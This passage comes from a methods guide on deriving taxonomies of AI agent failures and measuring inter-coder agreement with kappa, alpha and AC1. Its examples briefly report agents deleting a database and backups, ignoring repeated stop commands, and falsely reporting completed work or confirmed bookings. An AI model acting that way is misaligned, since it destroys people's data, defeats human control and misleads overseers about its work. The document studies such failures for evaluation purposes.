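So a team that adopted the last study's categories and logged 500 similar incidents could find as many as 60 that fit none of them, and that would still be consistent with the check. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the coders would have recognised a new category, and people who have spent weeks with a codebook get good at making incidents fit it. The first study also stopped because it had gone 100 traces without finding a new category, which makes that run weaker evidence than the same result from 100 freshly drawn traces.

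The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same kinds of system. Shah and colleagues studied popular Python projects, then surveyed 145 practitioners. About 84 per cent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but some asked for more on coordination between agents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 65 per cent of the incidents involve systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots whose user is present at every exchange. The researchers accept that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. They think a new category is most likely to be needed for agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, a case they never saw.

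A category that looked finished can need revision when the agent's architecture changes. Suppose the shop replaces its single agent with a manager agent that hands work to helpers. A helper falsely tells the manager that it has removed the duplicates, and the manager passes this on to the shop. The manager's report agrees with everything in its own record, so it's unclear whether the manager has misreported anything. Coders would never have met this question in another 500 traces from the old agent. A team that claims saturation should name the systems and tasks the claim is based on, and when a new design arrives, the team should go back to open coding on a first batch of its traces.

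### Starting from an existing list

The alternative is the deductive approach of sorting the traces into a published list of categories. This is quicker, and it makes comparison with other users of the list at least possible. It also covers failures missing from the team's own traces. A red team that has only tested agents with read-only access will never derive "deletes records" from its data, but the codebook should still include it. The weakness is that coders will force a new failure into the nearest available category, where nobody will notice it.

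*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* combines the two. It takes its top level from 2019 guidelines for designing AI products by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, which divide a person's interaction with a system into four stages: initially, during interaction, when wrong, and over time. It derives all the lower levels from 695 incidents in two public databases.

The researchers folded the borrowed "initially" stage into "during interaction". That stage covers what a person should know before relying on a system, such as what it is and what it can do. They merged the two because, in the incidents, those questions kept coming up while the agent was already working.

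Two of them then open-coded 200 randomly chosen incidents, describing what had broken down between the agent and the people around it in each, and grouped the descriptions into candidate failure modes. The whole team revised the candidates, splitting modes when the people involved could have done different things. For example, "no timely intervention" covers failures that someone could see but had no time to stop, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. "Intervention or handoff failure" covers attempts to stop an agent that didn't work, as when a Meta employee sent repeated stop commands to an agent that was deleting her email. The team merged modes when they described the same breakdown from different positions. Incidents in which users couldn't tell what an agent had access to went into "boundary violation", because the agent had also reached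 beyond what people thought they had delegated.

The two coders went through the 200 incidents again after every revision, and the 12 definitions took more than 16 rounds to settle.

When the two coders later coded 139 incidents, their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 in kappa, which corrects for chance. Agreement was highest for "unclear agent role", where a coder mostly has to establish whether people knew they were dealing with an AI and in what capacity. It was lowest for "accumulated behavioral drift", which requires comparing an agent's behaviour with how it behaved before, and a news report may barely cover that. These scores look strong, but the two coders had also developed the modes, and it is unclear whether any of the 139 incidents were among the 200 they had reread over sixteen rounds. The scores show that two people who built a codebook together can apply it consistently,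 but not whether other people could do so from the written definitions.

### Having language models derive the categories

Sixteen rounds of rereading takes a lot of work, and several groups have used language models for part of it. OPPO's team did this for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Five models from different companies open-coded the agents' runs with the help of a model-written analysis of each failure.

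The models differed widely in how finely they coded. On one half of the material, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 each produced 17 codes, while DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 197. On the other half, the counts ran from 29 to 477. Software then found pairs of codes with similar meanings, a model decided which of them to merge, and the team discarded codes that appeared too rarely, which left 51. Three human experts labelled samples of 24 or 54 runs in each of three rounds, with about five hours of discussion after each. The team arrived at 14 categories under three headings: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

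Discarding rare codes is risky in a taxonomy of harms, because an agent that destroys a backup once in a thousand runs matters more than one that pads its reports every day. It is a sensible way to shorten the list when a model produces 477 codes, but it would be safer to have a person review each rare code before it is discarded.

This taxonomy is also less data-driven than the term "grounded theory" suggests. The models started with three seed concepts based on earlier work, including MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. One seed, "Failure to Understand Requirements", is among the 14 final categories, with the same name and a definition that differs by one word. Its presence in the final set is weak evidence that it came from the data, though it may well be a good category.

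*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* automates the whole procedure with a system called AutoTraceGT. One model reads each trace in sections and writes codes of two to five words, each with the steps it covers and a short quotation. Another groups the codes from a batch of 30 traces into categories. A third compares these categories with the running codebook, then adds, merges, splits or flags each one and logs the reason. At the end, a model writes an account that arranges the categories around a central one. With a small model, a complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91.

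The log is the most useful part for anyone who has to defend a codebook, because readers can look up each decision to merge categories and disagree with it. In one run on software tasks, the category "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting examples. Over ten versions, the system merged ten later proposals into it, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", until it had 84 examples.

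AutoTraceGT treats its codebook as saturated when additions make up less than 20 per cent of its decisions in two consecutive rounds. That is a loose standard, although most runs on the software tasks ended well below it. When the researchers tightened it to 10 per cent, runs with one model took an average of seven more batches to stop. The system picks traces at random by default. Choosing them based on gaps in the codebook, as in theoretical sampling, produced no consistent gain.

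The researchers compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with taxonomies that human experts had built from the same failed traces. The "single pass" column gives results for a simpler method, in which the same model reads as many traces as fit in its memory at once and writes a codebook directly.

| Tasks | Human failure modes recovered by AutoTraceGT | Recovered in a single pass | Traces whose human explanation AutoTraceGT's categories covered |
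|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

The first column can't be a plain count of matched categories in every case, because the ALFWorld taxonomy has 15 failure modes and 75 per cent of 15 is 11.25. The figures are best read as approximate.

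They do show that software working without the experts' list reaches most of the same ideas. It does better in repeated rounds than in one pass, though part of that gain could come from reading more traces. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 categories the software found beyond the human list. They judged every one to describe real behaviour, and both considered 14 of them failures. One was an agent announcing a change of plan and then carrying on as before.

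Recovery is much weaker evidence that a codebook is complete. The human taxonomy is one group's reading of the same traces, so the score doesn't drop when a codebook omits a failure that the experts missed or that those traces didn't contain. The score also gives every category the same weight, so a codebook that recovers nine of ten failure modes scores 90 per cent whether the missing one is "repeats a search" or "deletes the backups".

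Recovery also doesn't show that the two codebooks would give the same counts. Suppose both contain "misreports the outcome", but one requires the trace to contradict the report, while the other also accepts a trace that lacks evidence for it. A judge comparing the definitions would probably call them a match. On the five invented traces, the strict version applies to two agents, the shop agent and the research agent. The loose version applies to four, because it also includes the coding agent and the travel agent.

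The number of categories depends partly on the tool's instructions. By default, AutoTraceGT is instructed to prefer merging categories to adding them. When the researchers gave the two options equal weight, the codebook for the software tasks grew from 20 categories to 26, although its overall content stayed very similar. Someone therefore has to decide how fine the categories should be, based on what the counts are for. The researchers recommend treating the discovered categories as hypotheses for people to review.

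### Writing a codebook entry

The people who made a category can apply it with only a name and some examples, but others need more guidance. Most codebooks provide it by following some version of the format that Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (1998). Each entry has a code, a short definition, a full definition, instructions for when to use the code and when not to, and examples. Here is a complete entry for the category from the five traces.

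| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Agent misreports the outcome of its work |
| Short definition | The agent makes a claim about its own work that the trace contradicts or does not support. |
| Full definition | In a message to a person or another system, the agent states or clearly implies that it took an action, completed a check or reached a result in the current task. The trace contradicts this, or covers the relevant steps and contains no sign of it. The label goes on the message. It applies whether the agent overstates or understates its success, and regardless of what it may have intended. |
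| Use when | The agent reports success after an error that it did not resolve. It reports a check that did not run or did not finish. It claims to have covered all of the material after covering part. It presents a pending or partial result as final. It reports failure when the task succeeded. |
| Do not use when | The report is accurate but leaves out something the agent did: use "omits a side effect". The claim is about the outside world, such as an invented court case: use "fabricated content". A tool wrongly returned "success" and the agent repeated it: use "tool error". The claim is too vague to check ("I was careful"), or describes a plan: no label. The trace lacks the relevant steps: mark "cannot tell". |
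| Clear example | An agent counts the duplicates in a database, finds all of them still present, and reports that it removed them. |
| Borderline, include | A hotel's site returns "payment pending" and the agent tells the traveller that the room is booked. The booking may go through later, but nothing had confirmed it when the agent sent the message. |
| Borderline, exclude | An agent whose test run timed out writes: "I changed the code but could not run the tests." |

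The short definition reminds coders of a category they already know, and the full one helps them settle disagreements. The full definition states where to apply the label and excludes the agent's intent from consideration. OPPO's taxonomy, by contrast, includes intent in its most common category, "Strategic Content Fabrication", which accounts for 19 per cent of failures and is defined partly by the aim of creating a false impression of credibility. A coder can check whether a cited statistic exists, but not whether the agent invented it with that aim.

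The "do not use when" lines take most of the work in writing an entry. Each exclusion should name the category that applies instead, since a coder told only that a label is wrong will improvise another. Writing these lines also exposes gaps in the rest of the codebook, such as missing entries for "fabricated content" and "tool error". Neither category came up in the invented traces, so the team now has to write both entries.

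Borderline examples are more instructive than clear ones, and a good codebook entry includes some that belong in the category and some that don't. The travel agent and the agent with the unfinished tests both lacked a final result, but only the travel agent claimed to have one, so only its case gets the label.

The entry still has no rule for the manager agent that passes on a helper's false report. The helper's message clearly qualifies. The manager's message could qualify too, since the shop received a false claim. But if the team treats helpers as tools, it could fall under the exclusion for tools that wrongly return "success". Either choice would work, but without a rule some coders will count one failure and others will count two.

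## Calculating agreement between coders

A team can measure whether coders interpret its codebook the same way by having two or more of them label the same traces independently and calculating how closely their labels match. Several statistics measure this agreement, and they can give very different values for the same labels, especially when the harm is rare.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

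Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read 100 traces and record whether each one contains a rare harm, then do the same for a common harm.

| | Both say yes | Both say no | Only Ana says yes | Only Ben says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Common harm | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of traces, so it is 90 per cent for both harms. It's easy to understand, but coders can score well without reading the traces. If Ana and Ben each said yes to 10 per cent of the traces at random, they would agree on about 82 of 100, and both would have said no to about 81 of those.

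Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

*P*o is the observed agreement. *P*e is the agreement expected by chance if each coder kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. For the rare harm, each coder says yes 10 per cent of the time, so *P*e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For the common harm, *P*e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. Kappa is negative when coders agree less often than expected by chance.

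Kappa works only for two coders, and both have to label every trace. It also has a less obvious flaw that matters a great deal for counting harms. In both rows below, Ana and Ben agree on 60 traces and disagree on 40.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only Ana yes | Only Ben yes | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced disagreement | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One-sided disagreement | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

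When disagreement is one-sided, with Ana reporting 70 harms and Ben reporting 30, kappa is higher than when they both report 50. This is because kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label, and coders who use the labels at different rates would agree less by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious defect, because a systematic difference between coders is itself evidence of unreliability. Krippendorff's alpha avoids it by estimating chance agreement from the coders' pooled labels.

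### Building alpha from the coincidence table

Alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

*D*o is the observed disagreement and *D*e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the rare harm, the calculation takes three steps.

The first step is to pair the labels within each trace, counting every pair in both directions. A trace where both coders say yes adds two yes–yes pairs. A trace where they differ adds one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair. These counts form a coincidence table, whose entries add up to 200, the number of labels the coders gave.

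| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Next comes the observed disagreement. Of the 200 pairs, 20 don't match, so *D*o is 0.10.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 200 labels, drawn at random, differ. That chance is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181 = 0.45. The same steps give an alpha of 0.80 for the common harm.

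The bag contains no record of who gave which label, so alpha treats coders as interchangeable. Drawing the second label without putting the first one back corrects for small samples, which is why alpha is 0.45 here and kappa is 0.44. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, calls alpha and kappa mathematically equivalent for two coders with no missing labels. They are often close, but they can differ by much more than rounding, as in the case of one-sided disagreement.

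The general formula is:

α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × Σ *o*ck δ²ck / Σ *n*c *n*k δ²ck

Here *n* is the number of labels in the table, *o*ck is the entry for categories *c* and *k*, and *n*c and *n*k are the totals for those categories. Both sums count each pair of different categories once. The last term, δ²ck, is the distance between the two categories. It equals 1 whenever the categories have no order, so it did not affect the calculation above.

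### More coders and missing labels

With three coders, a trace contains more pairs, so each pair counts for less. Suppose Ana and Ben label a trace yes and a third coder, Carla, labels it no. Counting both directions gives six pairs: two yes–yes, two yes–no and two no–yes. Each pair gets a weight of 1 / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of labels on the trace. Here the weight is one half, so the trace adds 3 to the table, one for each label.

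The same weighting handles missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four coders and 12 units, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only label on its unit, so the calculation leaves it out because it can't be paired. The other 40 give an alpha of 0.74. A team can therefore divide traces among many coders, as long as enough of the traces have at least two labels.

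The formula treats all missing labels alike, whatever the reason they are missing. The codebook entry for "misreports the outcome" tells coders to mark "cannot tell" when the trace lacks the relevant steps, and a team might treat that answer as missing. If Ben had answered "cannot tell" on the five traces where only Ana said yes to the rare harm, those traces would drop out and alpha would rise from 0.45 to 0.64, though the coders would be no closer to agreeing about them. It is safer to calculate alpha twice, once with "cannot tell" as its own category and once with it treated as missing.

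### Distances for severity ratings and sets of labels

Assigning a distance of 1 to every disagreement is too crude for a severity scale, because confusing "low" with "critical" is worse than confusing "low" with "medium". Hayes and Krippendorff's five observers rated a political challenger's chances on a four-step scale, and most of their disagreements were by a single step. Alpha for their ratings is 0.48 if the steps are treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ranks.

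Alpha offers several distances for ordered scales. The interval distance is the squared number of steps between two ratings. The ordinal distance also depends on how often coders used each rating. It adds half the labels at each of the two ratings to all the labels in between, then squares the total. If a team's coders gave 50 labels of "low", 30 of "medium", 15 of "high" and 5 of "critical", the ordinal distance is 1,600 between "low" and "medium" and 100 between "high" and "critical", while the interval distance is 1 for both pairs.

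| Disagreement | Interval distance | Ordinal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 1 | 1,600 |
| Medium or high | 1 | 506 |
| High or critical | 1 | 100 |
| Low or critical | 9 | 5,256 |

Only the relative sizes within a column matter. Under the ordinal distance, confusing "high" with "critical" counts one sixteenth as much as confusing "low" with "medium", because few traces are that severe. In most harm taxonomies, confusing the more severe levels should count more. The interval distance at least gives every step the same weight, and a team can write its own distances if it does so before seeing the results.

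When coders can give a trace several labels, the distance has to compare sets of labels. The Jaccard distance, a common choice, is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels used. If Ana labels the shop's trace "unauthorised access" and "false report", and Ben labels it only "unauthorised access", they share one label out of two and the distance is 0.5. Without such a rule, their labels would count as completely different. Krippendorff's software for such data is available from the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page. A single alpha for whole sets can hide a category that coders apply inconsistently, so the team should also calculate a yes-or-no alpha for each category.

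### Why rare harms get low scores

Ana and Ben disagree on 10 traces for each harm. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 18 traces for the rare harm and 50 for the common one. Their 10 disagreements are therefore more than half the number expected by chance for the rare harm, but a fifth of that number for the common one. When nearly every label is "no", chance produces few disagreements, so a few actual ones lower the agreement score considerably.

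The "yes" labels show the same thing more directly. At least one coder found the rare harm in 15 traces, but both found it in only 5 of them. Both found the common harm in 45 of the 55 traces where at least one coder did.

Kappa can be zero or negative even when coders agree on most items. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, reports kappas as low as 0.000 on parts of its data where one annotator gave every item the same label. For example, if Ana accepts all 50 items and Ben accepts 48, they agree on 96 per cent, but the agreement expected by chance is also 96 per cent, so kappa is zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which examines summaries of court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating on which coders matched 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point. With 28 items, that can happen if each coder gives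 a few items a lower rating but the two never lower the same item.

Splitting the data can lower alpha even when coders agree on most labels. *RedactionBench* (2026), which tests whether people agree on which parts of a text to black out, calculated alpha separately for passages that clearly needed redaction and passages that clearly didn't. Nearly every label within each group was the same, so alpha was low even where raw agreement was high. A team that calculates alpha only on traces already known to contain a harm will have the same problem.

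### The dispute over rare categories

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. To illustrate their side of the argument, suppose two coders each recognise 90 per cent of harmful traces and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82 per cent of traces however common the harm is. But kappa is 0.64 if 500 of 1,000 traces are harmful, and 0.25 if only 50 are. The lower score seems unfair because the coders are equally skilled in both cases.

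The coders' labels, however, are much worse when the harm is rare. With 500 harmful traces, each coder flags 450 of them and 50 harmless ones. With 50 harmful traces, each coder flags 45 of them and 95 harmless ones. About two thirds of the flags are now wrong, and a report based on them would count 140 harms when there were 50. The lower kappa reflects the fact that the same skill is no longer adequate.

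Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed a different correction, called AC1. He reasoned that coders guess only on cases they find hard, so chance agreement should be small when nearly all labels are the same. AC1 uses kappa's formula with another value for expected agreement. For a yes-or-no label, where π is the average share of "yes":

*P*e = 2π(1 − π)

For the rare harm, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88.

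| | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Both yes, of traces where either said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 5 of 15 |
| Common harm | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 45 of 55 |

AC1 is therefore higher for the rare harm, although the coders agree on a much smaller share of the traces that either of them flagged. In the example of the two equally skilled coders, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 when the harm becomes rarer, and most of their flags are then wrong.

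Krippendorff defends alpha on the grounds that an agreement coefficient should be zero when coders can't distinguish among the units, or when they might as well have drawn their labels at random. AC1 doesn't meet that standard. Two coders who each said yes to a random 10 per cent of traces would get an AC1 of about 0.78 and an alpha of about zero.

Kappa and AC1 can also differ widely on real data. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to one question only 11.8 per cent of the time. Kappa for their answers is 0.41 and AC1 is 0.85. Readers would judge the agreement very differently depending on which figure they saw.

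Researchers often attribute a low kappa to a category's rarity without investigating further. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) had two people code 100 turns by a chatbot that helps users reflect on their careers. Kappa was 0.34 for "challenge", where the chatbot raises a doubt that the user hadn't raised. The researchers explain that coders earn little credit for agreeing that a rare category is absent, and they also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.86. The adjusted figure is twice the proportion of turns on which the coders agreed, minus one, so they must have agreed on 93 turns.

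For 100 turns, only one set of counts produces both figures. Both coders marked 2 turns as challenges, and one coder marked another 7 that the other didn't, so one found more than four times as many challenges as the other. The researchers say this was the hardest judgement in their codebook, and the low kappa reflects that difficulty better than the 0.86 does.

Alpha is the better default for a harm taxonomy. AC1 and percent agreement measure only how often two coders will give the same trace the same label. Critics of kappa are right about very small numbers of positive cases, though. The annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* who scored 0.000 may have been careful and correct, but their labels vary too little to tell. The remedy is to code more examples of the rare answer rather than choose a statistic that gives a higher number.

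### The case of "Invisible failures"

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations into eight types. One type, "the drift", covers conversations that stray from what the user originally wanted. The two annotators agreed on it 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. For "the confidence trap", where a chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, agreement was only slightly higher, at 97 per cent, but kappa was 0.92.

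If the annotators used "the drift" about equally often, these figures imply that each applied it to roughly 5 per cent of conversations. Both would then have chosen it in only about a fifth of the conversations where at least one did. The two annotators would count similar numbers of drifts, but mostly in different conversations.

Both annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two researchers reviewed transcripts to develop the categories and supervised the models as they refined their guidelines. But the agreement figures compare only the two models' labels, so they can't show whether a person would have chosen the same ones.

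The models' readings weren't fully independent either. When the two annotator models worked from the transcripts alone, kappa across all the types was 0.52. It rose to 0.81 under a new procedure, in which three models, including the two annotators, first tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error". The annotators then chose failure types from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. Both read the same report, so the 0.81 doesn't reflect any disagreement about what had happened in the conversation. The models agreed less on the tags themselves, with an average kappa of 0.47 for those describing the chatbot's behaviour.

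Potts and Sudhof argue that high overall agreement matters most because they study broad patterns, not individual transcripts. This is reasonable for their main finding, that users give no sign of noticing most failures, since kappa for the "invisible" label was 0.83. The argument doesn't hold for "the drift", because how often a rare failure occurs, and in which conversations, are also broad patterns, and 94 per cent agreement on mostly absent labels is very little evidence about either.

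The formulas can also be used to find reporting errors. The study's detailed results give "the mystery failure" 93 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.84, which is possible only if the annotators used the label on about a third of cases. But Opus applied it to 10 of the 100,000 conversations, so the row probably belongs to another label.

### Thresholds

Two sets of thresholds are in wide use. Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and to discard anything lower. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch assigned verbal labels to ranges of kappa.

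| Value | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Discard |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Discard below 0.667; tentative conclusions from there to 0.80 |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Reliable |

Landis and Koch's labels are much more lenient than Krippendorff's standard. Ana and Ben's agreement on the rare harm is "moderate" by Landis and Koch's labels but unusable by Krippendorff's standard. Chen and colleagues' alpha of 0.64 for the decisive step in a failed trace is "substantial", but Krippendorff would consider it too low for even a tentative conclusion. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for their ranges, so when a report says only "substantial agreement", readers should look for the number.

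Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold has a better justification, but a narrow one. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta trace it to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. The remark concerns correlations, not counts, and assumes that coders' mistakes are random.

Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known true labels, added coding errors, and trained a neural network on the result. The network learned the real pattern despite random errors, even at low kappas. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels contained the same mistake. This sometimes happened with kappas above 0.8.

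Counts are just as vulnerable to one-sided errors. Suppose Ana finds a harm in 50 of 100 traces, and Ben finds it in 40 of those 50 and in no others. Alpha is 0.80, yet Ana's count is 25 per cent higher than Ben's. If Ana codes this year's traces and Ben codes next year's, the harm will seem to have fallen by a fifth even if it is equally common in both years. A team that passes the threshold should still compare how often each coder used each category.

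Krippendorff also ties the minimum acceptable alpha to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. An alpha of 0.70 may be enough to decide which failure engineers should look at first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a regulator that a harm has become less common.

### Intervals and sample size

An agreement score would differ slightly if it were calculated from another sample of traces. Bootstrapping estimates how much it would vary. A computer draws a new sample at random from the coded data, allowing the same item to come up more than once, and recalculates alpha. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a 95 per cent interval.

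Hayes and Krippendorff did this 10,000 times for the newspaper ratings. Their alpha of 0.76 has an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated that the true value had about a 1 per cent probability of falling below a minimum of 0.70 and a 95 per cent probability of falling below 0.80. These probabilities are more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance, because agreement far too weak to rely on can easily pass that test.

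Their method resamples pairs of labels. Five observers produce up to ten pairs for one article, and those pairs aren't independent. Resampling whole articles, or whole traces, is the more cautious choice.

Rare harms need much larger samples. A standard large-sample formula gives these intervals for kappa in Ana and Ben's two cases:

| | Kappa | 95% interval with 100 traces | Traces needed for an interval of ±0.10 |
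|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 0.44 | about 0.16 to 0.73 | about 830 |
| Common harm | 0.80 | about 0.68 to 0.92 | about 140 |

How well a team can estimate agreement depends on the number of traces that two people have coded, not on their share of the whole collection, as Nepal and colleagues point out about their own sample. A hundred double-coded traces are equally informative whether the team has 1,000 traces or a million.

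Coding 830 traces twice takes a lot of work, so a team may prefer to get more positive cases by adding traces it suspects contain the harm. But this changes the score. The two equally skilled coders described earlier would get a kappa of 0.64 on a sample where half the traces were harmful, and 0.25 on data where one in twenty was. The team therefore has to weight the added traces back to their real share before calculating kappa or alpha.

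A perfect agreement score should also be reported with a confidence interval. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes. A second coder, an engineer at Meta, labelled 20 incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels, and the two agreed on all 20. This gives a kappa of 1.00, with agreement expected by chance at 0.21. Bajaj calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently, but reports no confidence interval.

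By the calculation used earlier for new categories, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 per cent after 20 agreements in a row. Bootstrapping wouldn't show this uncertainty, because every new sample drawn from 20 agreements consists of 20 agreements, and the interval would run from 1.00 to 1.00. With the same expected agreement, a 14 per cent rate of disagreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82. That is still a good result, because a small sample can establish much more when the categories are fairly evenly represented. It doesn't cover the sixth class, operational failures, because the sample included only the five classes that had real incidents. The second coder also wrote a paper on agent failures that Bajaj cites, as she discloses. A coder with no connection to the work would be a harder test of the written definitions.

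### Choosing a statistic and reporting it

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two coders, one unordered label per trace | Alpha; kappa as well, if earlier studies used it |
| Three or more coders, or missing labels | Alpha |
| Severity ratings | Alpha with interval distances, or distances fixed in advance |
| Several labels per trace | A yes-or-no alpha for each category, plus one alpha with a distance for sets |
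| A rare harm | Alpha, with the counts of yes and no labels beside it |
| Coders decide where each failure starts and ends | A measure that also compares boundaries, such as gamma or Krippendorff's u-alpha |
| The final label combines several coders' judgements | The reliability of the combined judgement, as well as that of a single coder |

The last row can make a large difference. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade is 0.57, which is below Krippendorff's minimum. But the study relies on the average grade of a panel, and that average has a reliability of 0.80, measured by intraclass correlation instead of alpha. Both figures are worth reporting. If a team tests reliability with a panel but then has one person code everything else, it can claim only the single-coder figure.

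*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges and percent agreement together, because safety labels are often heavily skewed. Publishing the counts is even better, because readers can use the four numbers in Ana and Ben's table to calculate any of these statistics and see whether the disagreement runs in one direction. With more than two categories, a table of each coder's labels against the other's serves the same purpose.

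Readers also need to know how the team chose the traces, who the coders were and whether they had helped to write the codebook. The scores should come from labels given before any discussion. For the rare harm, a full report takes only a few lines:

> Two coders who had not worked on the codebook, Ana and Ben, separately labelled 100 random traces. Both found the harm in 5 traces, Ana alone found it in another 5, and Ben alone found it in another 5. Alpha was 0.45 and kappa was 0.44 (95 per cent interval for kappa about 0.16 to 0.73). We do not report a rate for this harm.

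## Testing the codebook in rounds and repairing weak categories

A low agreement score shows that coders read a category differently, but not which line of the codebook caused the disagreement. To find out, teams run trial rounds. Coders label a small sample, the team studies their disagreements and rewrites the codebook, and the coders then label new traces.

### Running a trial round

1. Fix the codebook for the length of the round, and draw a sample of traces that nobody used to write it.
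2. Have at least two coders label the whole sample without discussing it. They write down a reason for every label they found hard.
3. Calculate agreement for each category as well as overall.
4. Make a table of which categories the coders chose in place of one another.
5. Discuss the disputed traces. Each coder points to the passage in the trace and the words in the codebook that led to their label.
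6. Revise the codebook, and log each change with the traces that prompted it.
7. Start again with new traces.

The written reasons in step 2 are useful because coders may forget why they chose differently once they have heard a colleague's argument. It also helps to bring in someone new for the last round who can rely only on the codebook.

A small sample will leave rare categories untested. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed traces into 11 broad types of failure and 26 detailed ones. Random samples of 50 traces contained all the broad types but, on average, only 81 per cent of the detailed ones, so about five detailed types had no examples. Samples of 500 still missed about one detailed type.

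Step 3 matters because an overall score can hide a weak category. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, four experts judged several aspects of each run. The experts' agreement on whether agents had grounded their statements, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it, was only 0.398 by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two coders.

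### Reading the table of disagreements

Suppose Ana and Ben each give one primary label to each of the same 100 traces. They choose from "unauthorised access" and two categories from the codebook for the five invented traces, "misreports the outcome" and "omits a side effect". The rows are Ana's labels and the columns are Ben's.

| | Unauthorised access | Misreports the outcome | Omits a side effect | Total |
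|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Misreports the outcome | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Omits a side effect | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

In this confusion table, the coders agree on the 80 traces along the diagonal. Chance would produce 34 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.70. That figure describes none of the three categories well, because when each is scored separately as a yes-or-no label, "unauthorised access" has a kappa of 1.00 and the other two have 0.52 each.

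Both coders counted 30 misreports and 30 omissions, so comparing their totals would not have exposed the problem. Even if every label they agree on is right, the true number of misreports could be anywhere from 20 to 40.

The quickest repair is to merge the two weak categories into one, say "inaccurate report". All 20 disagreements disappear and kappa rises to 1.00, although nobody has read any trace differently. But the team no longer knows whether its engineers should check the claims in agents' reports or look for actions the reports leave out. If the next release produces 50 misreports and 10 omissions, the merged count will still be 60.

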